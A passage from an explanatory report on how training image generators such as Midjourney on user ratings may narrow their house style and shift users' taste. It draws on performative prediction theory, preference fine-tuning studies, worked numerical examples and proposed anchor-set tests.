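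Adding prompts usually improves the estimate more than adding pictures per prompt. Suppose the company makes 20 pictures for each of 200 prompts to estimate the share that are glossy. If the 4,000 pictures were independent and half were glossy, the 95 percent uncertainty interval would be about ±1.5 percentage points. But pictures for the same prompt tend to share a style, and if their correlation is 0.3, the interval widens to ±4 points. Spreading the same 4,000 pictures over 400 prompts would narrow it to ±3 points.

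Measuring variety within a prompt requires enough pictures to include the less common styles. *GRADE* (2024), a method for measuring variety in image generators, illustrates its scores with 100 pictures per prompt. A company that can't make that many for every prompt could make 100 for a few dozen prompts and ten for each of the rest.

The company can get an uncertainty interval for a change in the Vendi score by drawing prompts at random with replacement, calculating the average difference between versions, and repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. The company should draw prompts with all their pictures, because drawing individual pictures would put duplicates in the sets and make them look less varied than they are.

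People may mean different things by variety. In *Seeing Twice* (2025), a study of people comparing image generators side by side, several participants said one version of Stable Diffusion XL had the "most variation", but another called its outputs "least culturally diverse". Both judgments could be right if the first was about styles and the second was about people and places. People sorting the pictures therefore need a specific instruction, such as to put those with the same colours and rendering in one pile. If pictures from all the versions are sorted into the same set of piles, the company can calculate each version's Vendi score from how its pictures are spread among them.

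### What is known about Midjourney's versions

No public audit of this kind seems to cover Midjourney's versions up to 8.2. One would be hard for outsiders to run because Midjourney releases neither its models nor a public API, according to VidMuse's third-party guide, *Midjourney 8.2*.

The best evidence of a shared look comes from a set of Midjourney images discussed in Goree's *Why Does AI Art Look Like That?*, which researchers at Huawei generated from simple prompts such as "Armadillo". Averaging many of them pixel by pixel left a blue band around the edges of the top third, which did not appear in averages of real photographs or of images from two other generators. This suggests that many of the images followed the rule of thirds, a standard way of arranging a photograph. But an average doesn't measure how much the images vary, and this one doesn't compare versions.

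*An Exploration of Default Images* compares versions 6.0 and 6.1 by eye. The two versions gave very similar default images for the same prompt, but changing the random seed produced images that a viewer might not connect with one another. This suggests that the versions shared some habits, but default images come from prompts that the model doesn't understand, which are a poor guide to how it handles ordinary ones.

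The house style has also changed direction. *AI Art in Architecture* (2022) describes early Midjourney images as rather impressionistic, and more abstract than those of other generators even when users prompted for realism. By version 7, the default leaned toward photographic realism, according to a tester in Geeky Gadgets' *First look at new Midjourney V7 image generator*. Selection could have caused this change if users preferred realistic pictures, but so could a company decision.

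Midjourney's statements don't show whether its house style has narrowed. When it made version 8.1 the default, Midjourney wrote that "aesthetics remain consistent between V7 and V8.1", but gave no measurement. VidMuse lists bolder aesthetics among the improvements in 8.2, but a bolder default could be more or less varied than the old one.

User reports are mixed. The artist Tim Boucher wrote on timboucher.ca that Midjourney's images were often beautiful but always looked "Midjourney". He also counted 11 near-identical "sexy ladies" among 15 images featured on another site's homepage, though that count reflects the choices of whoever selected the images as much as it reflects the generator.

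In the discussion under *Please stop using mediocre AI art in your posts*, the essay's author ran the same watercolour prompt through Midjourney versions 2, 3, 4 and 6. The author liked version 3 for being dreamlike and a little weird, and felt that Midjourney had since become more generic. Another reader preferred version 4. The author thought version 6 did well on a different set of prompts. Other users have reported that the four pictures in a version 6 grid differ more from each other than those in a version 5.2 grid, which would mean more variety within a single prompt.

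*Midjourney V8 vs V7*, another web guide, reports that version 7 applied a strong default style, while the version 8 family follows prompts literally. If so, users may be able to get a wider range of styles than before, even if open-ended prompts still give similar results. These reports are all impressions from people who knew which version they were using and mostly looked at a few pictures.

Gwern's *Generative AI mode collapse* attributes "the Midjourney look" to training on preferences. This is plausible and fits Midjourney's own account of how its algorithms fill gaps in prompts. Gwern's *‘Midjourney’ directory* also lists a post by David Holz, Midjourney's founder, with the description "The perverse effect of optimizing for user ratings of images". The wording is Gwern's, and the directory gives no figures or details.

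Holz said in September 2023 that the company had other versions of its fifth model with better aesthetics but slightly worse coherence, according to CEOInterviews' *David Holz on model development* (2023). Holz said the company could have asked users to rate more images and released the result as 5.5, but worried that this would distract from version 6.

### Other generators

Open models allow firmer comparisons because anyone can run the old versions. *GRADE* found the most variety in Stable Diffusion 1.4, less in Stable Diffusion XL and the least in FLUX.1-dev, although none of them scored high. For "a bag on a cliffside", the newer models varied less in the bag's colour and position and in the background. The three models differ in size, data and training method, and FLUX.1-dev comes from a different company, so many factors besides ratings could explain the ranking.

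Neither Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 21 language models nor the before-and-after studies described in *Narrative Flattening* follow a commercial story generator through several rounds of its own users' ratings. There appears to be no published comparison of successive music generators, so claims that their songs are becoming more alike are based on listeners' impressions.

### Other causes of a house style

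Training data can produce a house style before anyone rates an output. Goree points out that Midjourney's armadillo stands in a landscape like southern Utah, where no armadillos live. The generator reproduces how people depict the world, and pictures of deserts are common in American visual culture. The composition may also come from the training data, since photography guides teach beginners the rules it follows.

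Captions in the training data can affect which style the generator uses when a prompt doesn't name one. If the captions always mention that a picture is a woodcut but never that a photograph is glossy, the generator may learn to produce glossy images for these prompts, even if the training pictures are very varied.

Many image generators also use guidance, a technique that pushes each picture toward a closer match with the prompt. Goree considers this the biggest influence on how AI images look. In idealised form,

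guided p(x) ∝ p(x given the prompt) × p(prompt given x)ʷ

where w is the guidance strength. Suppose half the pictures are glossy and the model considers them just 1.2 times as good a match for the prompt as the others. At w = 7, the glossy share rises from 50 to 78 percent. That is more narrowing than three rounds of selection cause in the three-style example, and nobody has rated anything.

Distillation, which trains a faster model to imitate a slower one, may lose some of the slower model's variety. In *Seeing Twice*, three participants noticed a lack of diversity in pictures from Latent Consistency, a distilled model. FLUX.1-dev is also distilled, but the comparisons involving these two models leave out the slower models they learned from, so they don't show what distillation changed.

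The people who run Midjourney have their own tastes. In an early interview reported in 80 Level's *Midjourney founder talked about its art style, copyright, what AI is*, Holz said, "We definitely want it to not look like photos." He found perfect photos a little uncomfortable and didn't want realism to be the default, so early Midjourney's painterly look was partly deliberate. Staff also decide which candidate version to release, as Holz's remarks about the fifth model show.

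Default settings can add a style that doesn't come from the underlying model. According to Midjourney's help pages, raw mode reduces the extra creative flair the company usually adds. Slashdot's *Midjourney Releases V7, Its First New AI Image Model* reports that version 7 was the first to turn personal profiles on by default, and quotes Holz calling it a "totally different architecture". Comparing versions 6 and 7 at their defaults would mix the effects of personal profiles and the new architecture with any effect of new ratings.

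A company can test most of these causes by changing one thing and leaving the ratings alone.

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Training data | Train two models on different mixes of styles |
| Captions | Name the style in every caption and retrain |
| Guidance | Generate the same prompts at several strengths |
| Distillation | Compare the distilled model with the one it imitates |
| Staff taste | Measure the candidate versions that staff rejected |
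| Default settings | Turn off profiles and added styling |

The guidance and settings tests require no training, so the company should run them first.

### Comparing models with and without ratings

To isolate the effect of ratings, a company would need two models that differ only in whether they were trained on user ratings. No platform seems to have published such a comparison. The nearest equivalents are experiments that further train an open model on a reward learned from people's ratings.

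In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the LAION aesthetic predictor and HPSv2 as rewards, repeating each experiment with three random seeds. They measured variety by mean pairwise distance, using two measures of visual difference, DreamSim and LPIPS. Two existing methods, ReFL and DRaFT, reached high aesthetic scores, but variety and fit to the prompt fell sharply. Since the starting model was the same, its original data and captions can't explain the fall.

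However, the training method made a large difference. Kang and colleagues' own method, which includes a KL penalty, reached high scores with the same aesthetic reward while keeping more variety. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* describes a method that kept variety closer to the original model's than a standard method did, with comparable rewards. A fall in variety after preference training therefore can't be attributed to the ratings alone.

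Other studies train models directly on choices between pictures. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) reports that every preference method it tested increased the Fréchet inception distance from the base model's 13.05. The increase was 3.34 for its own method, 4.97 for Diffusion-DPO (DPO adapted to diffusion models), and 5.23 at most. This distance rises when pictures become less varied or less realistic. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) shows Diffusion-DPO drifting toward oversaturated or distorted images as training continues, so part of the increase may come from damaged pictures.

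These experiments also differ from a platform's loop because they use other people's ratings instead of those from the generator's own users, and they don't repeat the whole cycle of release and rating. Ratings also played a part in training their starting models. Goree notes that Stable Diffusion trained on a part of the LAION collection selected for high aesthetic scores, which came from user ratings. If that selection had already narrowed the model, comparing it with a further trained version would miss that narrowing.

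A platform could run a better test with data it already has by training one branch on users' real picks and a control branch on the same candidate sets with a randomly chosen picture marked as the winner. Both branches would share the same starting model, prompts, number of training steps and default settings, and staff would not choose checkpoints by how their pictures look. In the three-style example with four candidates, one round should raise the glossy share to 57 percent in the real branch and leave it at 50 percent in the control. About 800 independent pictures from each branch would give an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The platform would still have to repeat the training several times, because two runs on identical data can produce somewhat different styles.

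## Testing whether the product has changed what users like

A company can measure how users' picks change its generator by training one branch on real picks and another on random ones. It needs a different test to find out whether the generator has changed what users like. Suppose glossy pictures won 56 percent of comparisons before a release and 68 percent six months later. Users may have come to like gloss more, the glossy pictures may have improved, or people who dislike gloss may have left.

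### Models that change their own data

A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that judges an applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears after the model's release. Ordinary machine learning treats this distribution as fixed. If it depends on the model, the company should care about

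performative risk of θ = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if its release produces data on which no other model would have a lower loss. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that its own release would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable model need not be optimal, and the same arithmetic applies to a reward model. Suppose users would like 70 percent of glossy pictures and 30 percent of plain ones. The platform gives high-scoring pictures more prominence, so for every point a prediction is above or below 50 percent, the share users like moves 0.2 points in the same direction. If the reward model predicts 70 percent for glossy pictures, users like 74 percent of them. The company refits the model to predict 74 percent, and users then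 like 74.8 percent. Retraining settles at 75 percent, where the model is stable because its prediction matches the outcome.

The optimal model predicts that users will like 83 percent of glossy pictures, although they would then like only 77 percent. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188, because it makes users' reactions more one-sided and therefore easier to predict.

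Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if users respond weakly enough and the loss meets certain conditions, but the losses of neural networks generally don't meet them. A company can check stability using only the data from its current release. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that to check optimality, the company would have to know how users would respond to every other model it might release. So if retraining no longer changes a model, the company knows only that the model fits its current users. In the example, the company can't tell from the final ratings that users originally liked 70 percent of glossy pictures.

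### Pleasing users or moving them

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a later survey with the same short title, split the performative risk of a new model θ into two parts. If φ is the model that users have now, then

performative risk of θ = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the new model's average loss if people go on behaving as they do now, and lowering it is called learning. The part in brackets is the change in loss caused by how people respond to the release, and lowering that is called steering.

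The same split works for approval. Suppose users like 60 percent of glossy pictures and 50 percent of painterly ones, and the generator makes equal numbers of each, so its approval rate is 55 percent. The company then releases a version that makes 90 percent glossy pictures. If taste stayed the same, approval would rise to 59 percent. But after six months, users like 70 percent of glossy pictures and only 40 percent of painterly ones, so approval is 67 percent. Of the 12-point rise, 4 points come from learning and 8 from steering.

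The company sees only the 55 and the 67. To find the 59, it needs ratings of the new pictures from people who still have the old taste. Asking current users to rate the old version's pictures would still give 55 percent, because they now like the glossy half more and the painterly half less. The company would notice the change in taste only if it looked at each style separately.

Steering in this sense covers every change a release causes in the data, including changes in users' prompts and in who stays on the platform. A company can therefore have a large steering effect without changing anybody's taste.

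### A model in which taste follows the output

In the basic framework, releasing the same model twice produces the same data both times. Taste probably depends on what people saw earlier, and Wei and colleagues include this history in their model. They describe each output by a list of features and users' taste by a list of weights. An output's reward is τ times the match between the two lists, where τ controls how sharply users choose. After each release, taste moves toward the generator's average output:

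new taste = (1 − δ) × old taste + δ × average features of the new version's output

The drift rate δ is the fraction of the distance that taste moves in one round. Suppose a generator makes 70 percent glossy and 30 percent painterly pictures, and users have no preference between them. With δ = 0.1, τ = 5, many candidates and no reference data, the mix and users' taste change as follows.

| Rounds completed | Glossy share of output (%) | Users who would pick glossy over painterly (%) |
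|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 50 |
| 1 | 70 | 55 |
| 2 | 74 | 60 |
| 3 | 81 | 67 |
| 4 | 90 | 73 |
| 5 | 96 | 80 |

If users' tastes didn't change, the mix would stay at 70 percent glossy and 30 percent painterly. If the generator had started with 70 percent painterly pictures, it would end up making almost only those, and users would prefer them. High approval after round five therefore doesn't show that glossy pictures were ever the better choice.

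Wei and colleagues prove a lock-in theorem for loops without reference data. If one output already dominates and taste is close to that output's features, the share of everything else shrinks by at least a fixed fraction each round, and taste converges on the dominant output. The loop can lock in on any output, provided no other output has identical features. The theorem covers only loops that start very close to full lock-in. For styles with no features in common, it requires the dominant style to begin with more than 87.5 percent of the output. The example in the table locks in even though it starts well outside that range.

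The CIFAR-10 runs described earlier ended up producing airplanes or cats, depending on what the simulated users preferred at first. The same thing happened with text. When simulated readers initially preferred sports, over 90 percent of GPT-2's output was sports news after ten rounds.

These runs provide little evidence about drifting taste because they used a drift rate of only 0.01. After 20 rounds, users' original preference still made up 82 percent of their taste, and a fixed preference for airplanes would also have led the generator to make airplanes. When Wei and colleagues raised the rate to 0.3, airplanes took over more slowly because users' taste first moved toward the generator's even mix of classes, weakening their preference for airplanes. A clearer test of lock-in would start with users who have no preference and vary the generator's initial mix, as in the table.

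### When reference data remove the dependence on the start

Mixing reference data into each round can make the loop reach the same outcome from any start. Wei and colleagues prove that it does if the share of users' picks in the training data, η, satisfies

η × (Lp + 2Lw) < 1

where Lp = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) and Lw = 2τ × e^(4τ). Lp limits how strongly the next version can depend on the current one, and Lw limits how strongly it can depend on taste. At τ = 5, the condition allows less than one picked picture in ten billion. Even if users had almost no preferences, it would allow picks to make up only a sixth of the data.

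The proof uses worst-case assumptions at every step, so a company may need much less reference data than this. For two styles with no features in common, many candidates and evenly split reference data, the exact requirement is that reference data make up more than τ/(τ + 2) of the training data, or 71 percent at τ = 5. If the company uses only 50 percent and users start without a preference, whichever style was ahead at the start eventually makes up about 73 percent of the generator's output.

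In the experiments, 90 percent reference data kept the output split almost equally among the ten classes for 20 rounds, whether users started out preferring airplanes or cats. Reference data can therefore hold the output steady against opposed tastes. But tastes drifted so slowly that the two groups of users still wanted very different things at the end, so the runs were too short to show tastes converging.

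Wei and colleagues assume the drift and choose its rate, δ, themselves. Nobody seems to have measured δ for users of image, music or story generators, so the model can't be used to predict whether or how soon a real platform would lock in.

### Changes in how people write prompts

The clearest evidence that people adapt to generators comes from their prompts. In *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) collected prompts from a public Midjourney chat channel in early 2023 and grouped them into 107,051 threads, each a series of attempts at one picture. Prompts that led to an upscaled image averaged 16.7 words, compared with 14.8 for the rest. They also contained more "magic words", such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which add little to a scene's description.

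In the 645 threads with at least ten prompts, users' prompts generally became longer and more repetitive as the thread went on, and used more magic words. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that users may be adding details they had forgotten or learning the kind of language that works best with Midjourney, and they find some support for both explanations. The effects are small, and people who try ten times for one picture are unusual.

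They also found that short prompts grew and long ones shrank toward a similar length, which they take as a possible sign that users converge on a range that works well. Part of this pattern would appear even if lengths varied at random. They grouped threads by whether the last prompt was longer than the first, and a thread that happens to start with a short prompt is more likely to end with a longer one.

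*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment in which 1,893 people were asked to recreate a target picture in at least ten attempts. People who used DALL-E 3, a newer image generator, came closer than people who used DALL-E 2, and their prompts were 24 percent longer. The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. This produced 51 percent of the improvement, so about half came from the better model and the rest from people changing how they wrote prompts. The prompts written for DALL-E 3 gave no clear benefit on DALL-E 2.

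Everyone in this experiment had a fixed target, so a change in what people wanted can't explain the new prompts. Behaviour can change a great deal within 25 minutes while the goal stays the same. A company that sees more glossy pictures after a release should check the prompts before concluding that users' tastes have changed.

A test for changed taste can use the same replay method, running old prompts on the new version. Suppose 50 percent of pictures were glossy before the release and 68 percent are glossy now. If last year's prompts give 56 percent glossy pictures on the new version, the generator accounts for 6 points of the rise and new prompts for 12. People may have changed their prompts because they now like gloss, or because they have learned that "highly detailed" gives them better hands, with gloss as a side effect. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn that training on such data could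 make a model favour the adapted prompts even more.

Studies of writing are similarly ambiguous. Wei and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, which found that generative AI made each writer's work more creative but made the writers' work as a whole less varied. This could happen without any change in taste, since writers who accept suggestions from the same model will tend to produce similar stories. To test whether taste had changed, researchers would have to ask the writers to judge other people's stories some time after they had stopped using the model.

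### Contrast and fatigue

An experiment on hiring shows that AI images can change how people judge other pictures they see in the same session. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 570 American adults to rate applicants for a customer service job. Everyone first rated the same four candidates. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to see eight profiles with either ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or AI-generated faces. All participants also saw the same twelve real candidates, mixed in with these eight profiles.

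Participants who saw AI faces rated the twelve real candidates 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness. They advanced 72.5 percent of the candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4 percent among participants who saw ordinary photographs. The retouched photographs had no such effect.

If house styles work the same way, people who have just looked at glossy portraits may rate a plain one lower. The study covered a single session, so the effect may be a temporary contrast rather than a lasting change in taste. Alvero and colleagues chose AI faces that earlier raters had found very attractive, averaging 5.75 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.99 for the real faces, so they can't tell whether attractiveness, polish, regularity or something else caused the lower ratings.

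Users may also get tired of a style. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish self-fulfilling predictions from self-negating ones, such as a forecast of light traffic that draws enough drivers to congest the road. Similarly, a style could lose its appeal as it becomes popular if people value it partly because it is unusual.

The output may narrow less if users tire of the dominant style. Suppose glossy pictures have a reward 0.5 higher than painterly ones when each style makes up half the output, and this lead falls by 0.2 for every 10 percentage points that glossy gains. The lead disappears at 75 percent glossy, so selection stops favoring glossy pictures there. If people tire of them only after months, however, the company may have trained several more versions on the earlier, higher ratings by the time the ratings fall.

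No published study appears to have followed people through months of using an image generator and measured whether they come to prefer its style or tire of it. Complaints that Midjourney has become generic could come from users tiring of its style, or from its images actually becoming less varied.

### Rating the same pictures in every round

A company can test whether its users' taste has changed by having them rate the same anchor set in every round. If people outside the platform rate it too, the company can account for changes in taste unrelated to the product.

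1. Choose pairs that show the same subject in two styles, such as a glossy and a painterly harbour of similar quality. Include pictures from the first version, the newest version and human artists.
2. Before the release, have long-standing users and people who have never used the product choose between the pictures in each pair.
3. Repeat this at fixed times after the release, with the same instructions and display.
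4. Subtract the change among unexposed people from the change among users.

In a hypothetical test before the release, the glossy picture won 56 percent of comparisons among users and 52 percent among unexposed people.

| Users after six months (%) | Unexposed people after six months (%) | Net change (points) | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 55 | +9 | The product moved users toward gloss |
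| 68 | 64 | 0 | Taste changed inside and outside the platform |
| 47 | 53 | −10 | Users tired of gloss |
| 56 | 52 | 0 | Neither group's taste changed |

In the top row, users moved 12 points and unexposed people moved 3, a difference of 9 points. With 2,000 independent comparisons from each group at each time, the 95 percent uncertainty interval for that difference would be about ±4 points. Comparisons by the same person are not independent, so the company should calculate the interval by resampling people rather than individual comparisons.

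Percentages can mislead when the groups start far apart, because moving from 90 to 95 percent takes a larger change in preference than moving from 50 to 55. The company can instead use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the win rates to reward gaps. Here the users' gap grows by 0.51 and the other group's by 0.12. The difference of 0.39 is large, because a gap of 0.5 between glossy and odd pictures was enough to cause the narrowing in the three-style example.

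Raters should not learn where the pictures came from. In the test of human and AI art described earlier, Chen found that for each of the 50 pictures, people who believed a human had made it were more likely to name it as their favourite. Long-standing users may get better at recognising the platform's work. If they also dislike AI art, their ratings could fall, and the company might mistake this for fatigue with the style. It can ask raters at the end who they think made each picture, and compare the ratings of people who guessed differently.

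A reward model trained on the earlier raters' ratings can misjudge new kinds of pictures even if nobody's taste has changed, so it is a risky replacement for those raters, although it would cost almost nothing. When Alvero and colleagues compared faces from Midjourney versions 6, 7 and 8 with real photographs, the generated faces' advantage in attractiveness shrank in automated scores but grew in human ratings, from 0.97 to 1.57 to 1.62 points. The human ratings all came from the same study, so a change in taste over time can't explain the disagreement.

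### Departures, novelty and exposure elsewhere

Comparing only people who rated in both rounds removes the false rise that departures cause, but it can still misstate the release's effect on the original users. Suppose that among 1,000 users, the 800 who stay go from choosing glossy outputs 57.5 percent of the time to 70 percent, while the 200 who leave go from 50 to 35 percent because they tire of gloss. The comparison would show a 12.5-point shift toward gloss, although the shift across all 1,000 was only 7 points. The company should therefore pay people to keep rating the anchor set after they cancel.

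A new style may excite or irritate users for a few weeks just because it is new. The company can measure again after one, three and six months to see whether the change lasts. It should also ask users to rate the set before they open the generator that day, to avoid the kind of contrast that Alvero and colleagues found. The anchor pictures also become familiar, so it helps to keep some back for later rounds and recruit some new raters each time.

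It is difficult to find people who have never seen the product's pictures, because the pictures appear in advertisements, articles and social media. The product's true effect on users would be 12 points if the 3-point change among unexposed people came entirely from seeing the pictures elsewhere, and 9 points if that change came from an unrelated fashion for gloss that affected both groups equally. Asking unexposed people how often they see AI images can help the company decide which figure is more plausible.

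There is also a theoretical reason to look beyond current users. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn from a sample of people, such as an app's existing users, but will affect a larger population. It derives limits on how wrong such a model can be when both groups react to it. In the worst case, the sample comes to confirm the model's predictions while the wider population does the opposite. For an image company, this would mean that users like each version more while potential customers like it less. The paper doesn't show that this happens on any platform, but if it did, a company that surveyed only its users would miss it.

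Users and outsiders also differ in ways the subtraction may not remove. People who join an image platform may already be developing a taste for glossy pictures, so their preferences might have shifted 9 points without it. The strongest test is to release the new version to a random half of users first and have both halves rate the anchor set three months later. About 1,500 independent comparisons from each half would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference. This test measures the effect of the new version relative to the old one, so the company would still need outsiders to estimate the effect of using the product at all.

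### Is a changed taste a harm?

People often learn to like things through exposure, and many are glad of it. Someone who hears a lot of jazz may begin to notice differences they used to miss. Jahani and colleagues treat adaptation to a generator similarly, as a skill that lets people benefit from better models. On this view, a user who comes to prefer the generator's usual style has learned something about pictures, and a company that trained its next version on the user's old taste would be ignoring what the user now wants.

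The opposing view is that the direction of the change and who chose it both matter. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner link steering to the power of digital platforms, which can push people toward whatever best serves the platform's objectives. A museum also influences its visitors' taste, but it doesn't usually show each of them more of what they picked last time. Jahani and colleagues see a related danger even in useful skills, because people who adapt too closely to one version may find it harder to adapt to the next.

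Showing users their picks from a year ago and asking which they stand by doesn't fully resolve the disagreement, because they would answer with their new taste. In the example where taste followed the output, users would have approved of either style by the end. Checking what else has changed may be more informative. If users can still appreciate a good painterly picture and now also enjoy glossy ones, they have lost little. If they now reject painterly pictures that they used to like, and this doesn't reverse after a few weeks with a more varied generator, the case for calling the change a harm is stronger.

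Some harms don't depend on whether users are happy with their new standards. In Alvero and colleagues' experiment, real candidates got fewer interviews because the people judging them had just looked at AI faces.

The company's intentions also matter. If it retrains on current ratings without considering the effect on taste, it may change what its users like by accident. Once it has run the anchor-set test, it knows roughly how much a release changes their taste, and it could start choosing versions for the taste they will create. It would then be searching for the performatively optimal model, which is much harder to defend as ordinary learning because the company would be deciding in advance what its users should come to like.
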